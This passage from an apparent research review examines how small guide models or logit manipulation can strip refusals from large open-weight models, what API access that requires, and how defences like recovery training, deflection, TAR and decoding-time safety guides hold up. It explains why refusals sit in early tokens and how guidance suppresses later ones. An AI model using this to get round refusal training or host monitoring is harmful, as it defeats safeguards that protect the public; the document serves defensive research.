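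The effect on quality is harder to compare. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Zhao and colleagues found an attack success rate of 99.4% and a harm score of 3.85 with guidance, compared with 93.7% and 3.73 after changing the weights. On the 100 questions, guidance had a larger lead in harm score, at 4.29 to 3.47. For Vicuna on AdvBench, changing the weights produced the higher harm score, at 4.38 to 4.31. These comparisons did not include the 70-billion-parameter model or measure accuracy.

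Suppressing refusal inside the model hardly affected general ability in Arditi and colleagues' chat models, but it did more damage to the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested. If Lu and colleagues' near-zero loss on maths holds more widely, guidance might preserve a reasoning model's abilities better than some changes to its internals. To find out, researchers would have to test both methods on the same reasoning models with the same difficult questions.

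### What guidance adds when modified models are already public

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The site's policy forbids models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for cyberattacks, while others remained available.

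People have published versions of many recent models with the refusals removed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares refusal removal in older and newer models and finds that it has not become uniformly more difficult. Other people had already published such versions of nine of the ten models in its experiments.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The copies are easier to run on ordinary computers, but they make the number of files much larger than the number of different models. The totals are approximate because an automated classifier sorted the files and no person checked its accuracy. They also can't be compared with the July figure to measure a trend, because the two counts used different methods.

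Copying makes models with their refusals removed hard to take down. Three accounts had produced 52% of the copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those accounts, which had published 936 copies, but 10a Labs found further copies of its models elsewhere. Removing refusals had required some knowledge of how a model works internally until a tool automated much of the work in late 2025. The number of new originals then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

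A tag does not guarantee that a model will answer everything. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 modified models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Some comply much more often. The creator of one modified GLM-5.3 claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, and Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. GLM-5.3 is also highly capable. According to Vonk's account of Anthropic's tests, it built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release.

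Guidance probably adds little for most people who want to misuse a model. They can download a capable model that already complies, and running it takes less memory and technical skill than combining three models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended modified models, and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. The growth in new applications began in mid-2025, before the surge in newly modified models but as ready-to-run copies were becoming easier to install, which also suggests that convenience matters.

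Guidance could matter more in less common situations, such as when a misuser wants a new model before anyone has published a modified version, or a very large one that few people have tried to alter. About 41% of the modified models and copies that 10a Labs counted had between 3 and 8 billion weights, so there are fewer to choose from at the largest sizes. But someone with the hardware to run a very large model can often afford to have its weights changed too.

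The strongest reason to study guidance is that it might work where changes to the weights fail. If developers find ways to make refusal training survive further training or editing, the modified versions that misusers now download would become scarcer or less useful. But if a safeguard protects only against changes to the weights, a guide model could still alter the large model's token distribution.

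## What access to the large model is needed

A guide model acts on the large model's scores for the next token, after the large model computes them and before the software picks a token. Guidance therefore requires a way to see or change those scores at every step, but not access to the weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model can see and change its scores, but people who use the leading reasoning models through a company's API mostly can't do either.

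### From full control to text only

| Access | What the user sees | What the user can change | Token-by-token guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Weights, internal states and all logits | All of them | Possible |
| Host that returns the full token distribution | A probability for every token | Which token comes next | Possible but slow |
| API that returns a few top probabilities | The 5 to 20 likeliest tokens | The choice among those tokens | Degraded |
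| API that accepts token biases | The text | The logits of chosen tokens | Degraded |
| Text only | The text | The prompt | Blocked |

A user who runs downloaded weights, whether on their own computer or a rented one, also runs the software that turns logits into words, and can add a guide's adjustment at that step. The tests of guidance against refusal training described earlier all used open-weight models.

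A company could also keep the weights private but return the probability of every token. Liu and colleagues designed proxy-tuning to work with this kind of access. They encourage developers to share at least their models' output probabilities so that customers can adapt a model they can't download. APIs usually report the natural logarithm of each probability, which works as well as the logit because the two differ by the same amount for every token at a given step.

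Guidance over such a connection would be slow, because for each token the user has to receive the model's scores for the whole vocabulary, choose a token and send the longer text back. For a vocabulary as large as gpt-oss's, each set of scores takes up about 400 kilobytes at two bytes per score. A 1,000-token reply, which is about 4.5 kilobytes of text, would therefore require 1,000 requests and about 400 megabytes of scores. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer this level of access.

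### What five probabilities allowed

Liu and colleagues tested the next lower level of access with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose weights are private. The API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also started a new turn with every request, so the researchers couldn't have the model continue a half-written reply. They therefore chose multiple-choice questions about the news, where each answer was one token and only the letters A, B, C and D mattered.

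GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021, while the 3,531 questions dated from June 2022 to December 2023. To make a guide that knew about recent events, the researchers retrieved ten articles for each question and continued training the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on them. They then used the difference between the outputs of the updated and original Llama models to adjust GPT-3.5's probabilities for the four answer letters.

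Suppose GPT-3.5 gives A 40%, B 35%, C 15% and D 5%. The new articles have multiplied the small model's probability for A by 0.8 and for B by 1.4, and left C and D unchanged. Applying the same factors to GPT-3.5's probabilities gives A a weight of 0.32 and B a weight of 0.49, so the answer changes from A to B.

In the experiment, guidance raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The updated Llama model scored only 37.2% by itself and the original 28.4%, so a weak guide improved a much stronger model. The gain is statistically significant but amounts to only about 80 questions. To save computation, the researchers trained the guide on articles they found by searching for the test questions. This gave it an unusual advantage, and a guide trained on general news might have helped less.

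The researchers left out the 1.8% of questions for which none of the four letters was among the five visible tokens. In ordinary writing, the hidden part of the distribution matters much more. Suppose an API shows five tokens with a combined probability of 96%, the least likely of them at 2%. The user can tell only that each hidden token has a probability of 2% or less. If a guide multiplies the probability of one hidden token by 50 and leaves the rest alone, that token ends up with about 50% if it started at 2%, but 0.05% if it started at 0.001%, and the user can't tell which is right.

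With a short list of tokens, a guide can reorder the tokens on it but can't reliably promote a token that isn't on it. In Liu and colleagues' arithmetic tests, guidance made large models write hash marks, which a list of five tokens would probably have left out.

This limit also gives refusals some protection. When a well-trained model begins its reply to a harmful request, it puts nearly all its probability on refusing, so a short list may contain only ways to begin a refusal. A list of 20 is more likely to include other openings, but it still covers only about one in 10,000 tokens in gpt-oss's vocabulary.

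### Changing scores without seeing them

A token bias is a number that the service adds to a token's logit before picking the next token. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives a range of −100 to 100. A bias of 1 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7 and a bias of 5 by about 148, while −100 in effect bans the token and 100 forces the model to use it. A developer might use biases to keep a word out of a product's replies, or to limit a classifier to "yes" and "no".

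Proxy-tuning adds numbers to logits, as logit biases do, so a user could in principle apply a guide's adjustment through biases without seeing the large model's scores. But the biases in a request stay the same for the whole reply, whereas a guide's adjustment depends on the text so far. For example, when someone asks for the capital of France, a guide may raise the score of "The" as the first word, but a fixed bias would keep raising it for every later word.

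Changing the biases at each token would require a separate request per token and an API that can continue an unfinished reply. Some newer services do not allow requests to continue a reply. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google released in July 2026, returns an error if a request ends with part of the model's own reply.

At the lowest level of access, the user sees only finished text. A guide model then cannot steer individual tokens, but a reward model can still choose among complete answers. OpenAI's API can return up to 128 answers to one prompt, but the company charges for the tokens in all of them and can run its filters on each one.

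Hidden reasoning is another obstacle, because a guide needs the same text as the large model to compute its adjustments, and many providers hide their models' chain of thought. Anthropic returns Claude Opus 5's reasoning as empty blocks by default, and customers can ask only for a summary, which is not detailed enough to guide the reasoning. Customers also cannot alter the reasoning afterwards, because their software has to send the blocks back unchanged when the model is using tools, and the API rejects edited blocks.

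### What the main APIs offer in late 2026

OpenAI's API still has settings for returning up to 20 top token probabilities and for biasing tokens, but not for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the probability settings unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore return no probabilities. The guide doesn't mention biases, and the API reference warns more generally that newer reasoning models may not support every setting.

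Even where OpenAI allows requests for token probabilities, they have sometimes failed. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user got GPT-5.2 to return the probability of its chosen token but hit a server error when asking for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives without an error.

Google offered token probabilities for its Gemini models, then withdrew them from newer versions. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Google's cloud service in July 2025. About a year later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer called J_Kvt asked on Google's forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash,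 but according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google began redirecting requests for the 2.5 models to newer ones on December 1, 2026.

Google has also removed simpler controls over how its models pick tokens. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for July 2026 state that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for temperature and for two settings that limit the choice to more likely tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a customer changes any of these three settings.

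Anthropic offers an interface for software written for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the settings for log probabilities, top probabilities and token biases as "ignored", so a request containing them still runs, but they have no effect.

Hosts of open-weight models tend to offer more access. The API specification from Weights & Biases, which runs such models for customers, has fields for token biases and top probabilities. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, documents a setting for how many top probabilities Fireworks, another host, returns with each token. These listings don't prove that every model on those services supports every setting. But a developer who has published a model's weights can't stop a host from offering these settings, and a customer who wants more access can switch hosts or download the model.

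### Why companies restricted these features

A model's output probabilities reveal more about it than its text does. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of some hosted OpenAI models through ordinary API access. They informed the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

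That research explains the first restrictions better than the latest ones. OpenAI gives no reason in its reference pages for withholding reasoning models' probabilities, and there was none in the reply on Google's forum. The companies may also want to make their models harder to copy, or to keep the chain of thought private. The probabilities may also be less useful after a model has reasoned, because once it has concluded that the answer is B, it will give "B" a probability near 100% even if the reasoning was shaky.

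The restrictions also harm users who have no interest in a model's weights. Suppose a company uses a model to sort emails into "spam" and "not spam", and has a person check any email for which the model is less than 90% sure. If the model returns only text, the company can't tell whether the model was 55% or 99% sure that an email was spam. The company could ask the same question 100 times and count the answers, but it would pay for 100 requests, and its estimate of a true 90% probability would still have a standard error of 3 percentage points.

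Developers have complained about this kind of loss. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that the probabilities their classifier used had stopped working overnight. Another, in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, described trying to use them for several projects over almost a year of intermittent access. Restrictions also prevent benign guidance, such as using a small model to keep a private one up to date.

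### The cost of running the large model

Someone who wants to guide a large model without these limits has to run it on their own computer or a rented one. The large model takes most of the computation, since two 7-billion-weight guides add only about 20% to what a 70-billion-weight model needs.

The delay can be worse than this figure suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' reasoning tests, small guides slowed text generation by a quarter, although they added only about 9% to the weights in use.

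Memory is often the bigger obstacle. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-weight model needs 140 gigabytes and the two guides need another 28. Two chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold the large model but not all three. Compressing every weight to half a byte reduces the total to 42 gigabytes, which fits on one chip. However, compression can reduce quality, and the text being generated also needs some memory.

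The 20% figure is also based on a large model that uses all its weights for every token. Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their weights per token. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, uses only about 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. Two ordinary 7-billion-weight guides would use 14 billion, so guidance would nearly quadruple the computation. A guide for such a model would have to be very small to add little computation.

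All of a model's weights have to be in memory, even those it doesn't use for a given token. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion per token. Even at half a byte each, its weights take up 500 gigabytes and need at least seven 80-gigabyte chips. Two 7-billion-weight guides would increase the computation by about 44% but the memory by only 1.4%.

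For the largest open-weight models, the main expense is a server that can hold the model. Someone with only an ordinary computer can't run these models, but a company or a well-funded group can rent such a server by the hour.

### What a host can monitor

A host receives every prompt and produces every reply, so it can check both, even when a customer influences which tokens the model picks. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers that look for cyber and biological misuse while the model is writing. They can pause a reply for several seconds or block it. OpenAI acknowledges that they sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially in security, where defence and attack can look alike at first. Claude Opus 5 also has cybersecurity classifiers, and customers can have refused requests sent to an older Claude model.

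Hosts can also trace misuse to individual users. OpenAI asks companies that build on its models to send a stable, anonymised identifier for each of their users. Google Cloud made a similar label generally available in November 2026, so it can act against one abusive user without suspending a reseller's whole project. In October, Google began storing requests by default for new paying projects on its Gemini API, though customers can opt out. Only approved customers can use Google Cloud's cybersecurity version of Gemini 4.

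Some controls depend on how the service picks tokens. Anthropic announced in its *Release notes* for November 3, 2026 that text from three Claude models now carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies it as machine-written. For one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing if the customer has changed the temperature or similar settings. A guide model that changed which tokens were picked might disrupt a watermark in the same way.

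Someone who runs an open-weight model at home faces none of these controls, whether they steer the model with a guide or edit its weights. Renting a computer leaves a customer record with the cloud company, but requests to the model don't normally pass through that company's software, as they would with an API. A developer who offers a model only through an API for its first few months has these controls during that time and loses them when it publishes the weights.

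## Training refusals that last

Once a model's weights are public, how well its refusals hold up depends on how it was trained. Researchers have proposed many ways to make refusals more durable, and some work well against the attacks they were built to stop. But researchers have done little testing of these defences against small-model guidance. In the one direct test described here, guidance still succeeded about nine times out of ten.

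### Making harmful answers less probable

Zhao and colleagues followed their attack on Llama 2 with a defence. They took 200 harmful requests paired with harmful answers and used gradient ascent to make the 13-billion-weight chat model less likely to give those answers. Ordinary training on an answer $y$ to a request $x$ lowers the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which makes the answer more probable. Gradient ascent raises the loss instead.

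They stopped after 100 steps, and the model's abilities barely changed. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 31.5% of a set of arithmetic word problems, down from 32.2%. With three examples, its score stayed at about 35%.

The defence cut the success rate of attacks that only change how the software samples tokens, for example through the temperature, by 20 to 40 percentage points. It cut the success rate of guidance by only 5 to 10 points, from about 99% to roughly 89–94%. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 20% without naming an attack, but the detailed results show that this figure doesn't apply to guidance.

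Gradient ascent may explain part of this. Ordinary training raises the logit of each token in the training text, most strongly when the token is improbable, and gradient ascent reverses that push. A chat model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer a very low probability, so gradient ascent pushes them down at almost full strength, but it has little effect on later tokens that follow naturally from the opening. At first, the training therefore mostly strengthens the refusal at the start of the reply, which is the part a guide shifts most easily.

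In the earlier example of an assistant that refuses to reveal how novels end, a guide brought the chance of starting an answer back up to 90%. If a defence lowers the logit for starting an answer by 1, the guided assistant still starts one 77% of the time. Lowering the logit by 3 reduces this to 31%. But any reduction is finite, so stronger guidance can cancel it, and this may reduce the quality of the text.

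Training for longer would lower the logits further, but it is risky because the push on a token gets stronger as its probability falls, and the loss has no upper limit. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that maximising this kind of loss can make training diverge.

### Returning to a refusal partway through

Because refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, Qi and colleagues trained a model to break off a harmful answer that had already begun. They used 256 examples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model received the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and training made the refusal more probable as the continuation. Half the time $k$ was zero, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The full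 objective was to minimise

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] \;+\; 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The second term covers harmless requests $x'$. The original model wrote their answers $y'$, so this term preserved the model's normal behaviour.

Suppose the assistant needs ten sentences to reveal a novel's ending, and recovery training gives it a 30% chance of going back to a refusal at each sentence. It will then finish only 2.8% of the answers it starts.

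Qi and colleagues used the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. After the training, its predictions differed much more from the base model's at later tokens of harmful answers. Attack success rates fell sharply, as these figures in percent show:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already contains 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Reply already contains 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0 | 4.5 |
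| Text added to the prompt by an automated search | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Changed sampling settings, 330 requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Changed sampling settings, 100 requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model lost little helpfulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Other training methods can have a similar effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* links its method's deeper suppression of unsafe tokens to better resistance when a reply already contains the start of a harmful answer.

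Qi and colleagues didn't test recovery training against a guide model, and it might or might not withstand one. Zhao and colleagues found that the predictions of their two small models became more alike as a reply got longer, so the guide had less influence later. A guide that mainly gets the large model past its opening refusal might therefore fail to prevent a second refusal 50 tokens later.

But guidance can act on every token, and an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt the guide to it. If the guide cut the assistant's chance of returning to a refusal from 30% to 3% at each sentence, the assistant would finish 74% of the answers it started. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that someone who can alter the logits at every step can suppress a later refusal in the same way as the first.

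Recovery training also gives limited protection against fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained model on harmless data, it kept more of its refusals than the original model did. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove the refusals, though in several cases the attack success rate stayed below the original model's.

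Qi and colleagues tried a different fine-tuning objective, which strongly penalises changes to the first five tokens of a reply and lets the rest change more freely. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the Llama 2 chat model's attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary objective. The method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company chooses the objective, but people who have downloaded the weights can choose a different one.

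### Giving a safe answer in place of a refusal

Rachidy and colleagues trained models to give a safe answer on a related topic when something prevents them from refusing, so the response contains no refusal for an attacker to suppress. In one example, a user asks for ways to steal valuables from a museum, and the model explains how museums protect their collections.

They started with 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o turned each one into a harmless question on the same topic, and a Mistral model with 7 billion weights wrote a safe answer to the harmless question and a harmful answer to the original. Both answers began with the same cooperative phrase, so the model being trained had to learn a difference in content. The researchers repeated this with 34 opening phrases, which gave 3,400 sets of a request, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. They used 2,890 for training and the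 rest to check its progress. For each set, the loss was

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\right) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that the first is preferred. The first term makes the safe answer more probable relative to the harmful one. The second term raises the safe answer's absolute probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

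They then tested three models on the 520 AdvBench requests, with and without an attack that manipulates logits. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was harmful. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | No attack, original | No attack, trained | Attack, original | Attack, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 92.6 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3B | 6.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 | 8.5 |
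| Mistral Instruct, 7B | 36.2 | 0.4 | 94.7 | 13.1 |

On Llama 2, deflection protected the model better than recovery training, after which the attack still succeeded 59.4% of the time. Without an attack, the trained models still refused most harmful requests openly. The largest change was in Llama 3.2, whose refusal rate fell from 95.8% to 85.6%. Scores on short tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic stayed within a few points of the original models' scores.

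When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 on the same data with DPO instead of their own objective, the attack succeeded 72.6% of the time rather than 8.5%. A possible reason is that DPO trains only the gap in likelihood between the two answers, and a model can widen that gap by making the harmful answer less likely without making the safe one more likely. The second term of the researchers' loss gives the model something else to say when it can't refuse.

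Unlike guidance, the attack in these tests manipulated logits without a second model. It forced a cooperative opening and penalised words associated with refusal. A guide model recalculates its adjustments at every token and can favour harmful content directly, so it might steer a deflected answer back to the original question. That would require influencing the substance of the answer, which is harder for a small model than preventing a refusal. These results therefore give some reason to think deflection would help against guidance, but they don't show how much.

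The experiments were also small, with 100 original requests and no model above 7 billion weights. The attack made the text worse too, so the deflected answers were not always useful. When asked for a fake news story about a politician, the trained Llama 2 explained, with many spelling mistakes, how to check whether a story is true.

### Training against simulated tampering

The most direct way to prepare a model for tampering is to tamper with it during training. Tamirisa and colleagues do this in a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They first give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. Then they repeat the following steps:

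1. They fine-tune a temporary copy of the model, as an attacker would.
2. They measure how far the copy has lost its safeguard.
3. They adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would do less damage.
4. As part of the same adjustment, they penalise changes to how the original handles harmless text.

With $\theta$ for the model's weights, the training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

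The first loss, $L_{\text{TR}}$, is high when the attacked copy behaves badly. The second is high when the original model predicts harmless text poorly or when its internal activations on that text have drifted. TAR works out which changes would improve the attacked copy and applies them to the original. This is an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to trace how each original weight affects every step of the simulated attack.

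Tamirisa and colleagues tested refusals on Llama 3 8B Instruct with five fine-tuning attacks. In the paper's table, the average attack success rate afterwards was 72.5% for the ordinary model and 63.9% for the TAR version (61.7% in the text). Another defence, which disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful requests, did worse than no defence, at 84.8%. TAR's improvement was small, and the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

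TAR did better when the aim was to keep a model from answering expert questions. On multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge, the undefended model scored 70.5%. After up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR version averaged 35.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The best earlier method ended at 61.3%. But TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

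This success depended on how the researchers measured the attacker's progress. When they tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. The effect lasted longer when they trained the attacked copy to spread its probability as evenly as possible over all tokens.

TAR can prepare a model only for attacks like the ones it simulates during training. It was less reliable against some fine-tuning methods that differed from these. An attack that uses a guide model differs even more, because it never changes $\theta$. The simulated attacks therefore don't train the model to resist guidance, and any protection would have to come from its original safeguard or from side effects of the training.

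### How defended models did in TamperBench

Developers of defences usually choose their own attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. The results can also be too optimistic. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers tested the defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

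Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine threats. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences, and the developers of those defences had published the weights. Two of the threats were fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusals by accident. Six were forms of harmful fine-tuning, and the ninth altered the model's internal representations while the model was running.

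An attack's success can depend on details such as how fast the model learns, so the researchers tried 40 configurations for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful one in which the tampered model retained at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5%.

This limit matters because tampering can damage a model so badly that it may be of little use even if it complies with every request. Without the limit, the most harmful configuration of one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

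The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether a reply complies and how specific and convincing it is. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised scores.

The defended models did little better. One used contrastive representation learning, which trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart. When the fine-tuning data was harmless, its average harm score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious attacks, both models averaged 0.85, and their worst scores were 0.87 and 0.88.

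TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but its model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Around 8 points of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The model may therefore have been less harmful partly because it was less capable. Tamirisa and colleagues had concluded that their refusal model's abilities were mostly intact, based largely on its conversation score.

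Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the average harm score under malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR reduced that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. On Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the remaining four defences left the average within 0.04 of its value with no defence.

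Defences can work against weaker attacks. In another experiment, the researchers limited the attacker to a short fine-tuning run on mostly harmless data and adjusted two of the defences to resist it. One of them, Booster, then cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. But every defended model still scored at least 0.82 against a full-strength version of the same attack. So a defence might stop a careless or poorly equipped attacker, but not one willing to try several approaches.

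Larger models seem no safer, although the evidence is thin. In preliminary tests with one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3 reached a harm score of 0.93 with 70 billion parameters and 0.83 with 8 billion. Qwen3 reached 0.86 with 32 billion parameters and 0.81 with 8 billion.

Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on resistance to tampering. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were usually less harmful than their base versions, while instruction-tuned Llama 3 models were usually more harmful. The Llama models refused about as often as their base versions but gave higher-quality answers to harmful requests.

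All nine threats in TamperBench change either the weights or the internal representations, so the benchmark doesn't test decoding with a second model. The closest threat is the one that acts while the model is running, and it had a relatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. But it changes activations inside one model, so its effect is a poor guide to what would happen if a second model adjusted the final logits.

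*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers of defences limit their claims to the specific threats they have examined rigorously. By that standard, a good result against fine-tuning shouldn't count as evidence of resistance to guidance.

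### Using a small guide to strengthen refusals

A small guide model can also make a large model safer. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) gave recovery training to TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. They then used it to steer models with 7 and 13 billion weights, without having to train the larger models.

At each step, the software combines the large model's probability for a token, $P_L$, with the small model's, $P_S$:

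$$P_L + \alpha\,(P_S - P_L)$$

A single value of $\alpha$ worked badly. The large model still completed harmful answers when the value was low, and the small model's limited ability made ordinary answers worse when it was high. The software therefore chooses between two modes based on how much the models agree. The small model drafts several tokens at a time, and the software tracks how many of them it accepts using the combined predictions.

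When the two models mostly agree, the request is probably harmless. The software then uses a low $\alpha$ and considers mainly tokens that both models rank highly. If the large model's top tokens are not among them, the software uses the large model's list instead. When the models often disagree, the large model may be starting to answer something that the small one would refuse. The software then raises $\alpha$ and considers the top tokens of either model, so that a refusal stays available even if the large model gives it a low probability.

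If the large model gives a refusal a probability of 5% and the small one gives it 95%, the combined probability is 32% with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and 77% with $\alpha$ at 0.8. The researchers used these values of $\alpha$ as starting values for the two modes with Llama 2. Their software always took the most probable token, so in this example only the higher $\alpha$ would lead to a refusal.

They tested the method on replies that already contained the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. For comparison, they also gave the two smaller target models recovery training directly. The results, in percent, were:

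| Model | Measure | No defence | Direct recovery training | Small safety guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | Attack success | 34.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | Arithmetic score | 15.9 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | Attack success | 32.4 | – | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | Arithmetic score | 32.3 | – | 26.5 |
| Vicuna, 7B | Attack success | 68.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 |
| Vicuna, 7B | Arithmetic score | 24.6 | 11.0 | 22.4 |

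The guide protected Llama 2 about as well as direct training did, and it protected Vicuna much better. It lowered arithmetic scores less than direct training did, but the 13-billion-weight model still lost nearly 6 points. Helpfulness ratings fell by less than 4%. The guide also caused few unnecessary refusals. With the guide, the smaller Llama 2 model refused 20.8% of harmless requests that sound sensitive, compared with 20.0% without it and 29.6% after direct recovery training.

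Because the small guide model drafted tokens for the large model to check, the method also cut the average time per token, by 11% for the smaller Llama 2 model and 29% for the larger one. Wang and colleagues did not test models with more than 13 billion weights, so it isn't clear how well such a small guide would work with the much larger models that people now download.

Other safeguards at this stage don't need a guide. High temperatures make a model more likely to answer a request it would usually refuse. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), the software first generates a short trial reply from the model's most probable tokens. If the trial begins like a refusal and continues as one, the user receives it. Otherwise, the software discards it and samples a reply at the chosen temperature.

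Howard and colleagues tested this on seven models, including recent ones from the Qwen and Gemma families. For requests that each model refuses when it always takes its most probable token, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 2 preserved 91.9% of the refusals, and the trial reply raised this to 98.3%. The trial reply added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical time for requests that the model didn't refuse.

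These methods work only where a trusted host controls the decoding software. They don't change the large model's weights, so people who run the weights themselves can leave out the safety guide or the trial reply. The internal warning signs in *Any-Depth Alignment* have the same limitation, because whoever runs the model has to insert the markers and read the model's activations.

Many people use open-weight models through a host, though, and a host can apply such safeguards to every model it runs. One small safety guide could serve all the large models that share its vocabulary, without retraining them. The host would have to keep control of token selection. If customers could adjust the scores after the safety guide had acted, a customer's own guide could reverse its changes.

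## Limiting what an open-weight model knows

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that anyone who overcomes its refusals gets mostly guesswork. The main method is pretraining data filtering, which removes text on a dangerous subject before the model learns from it. In small models, filtering has withstood far more tampering than other safeguards. But it made little difference in gpt-oss, and no published study seems to have tested a filtered model against a small guide model.

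### Filtering the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe the most detailed public experiment. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, all with the same design and on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens. Some models learned from the full collection and others from a version without documents related to biological weapons. The filter had two stages:

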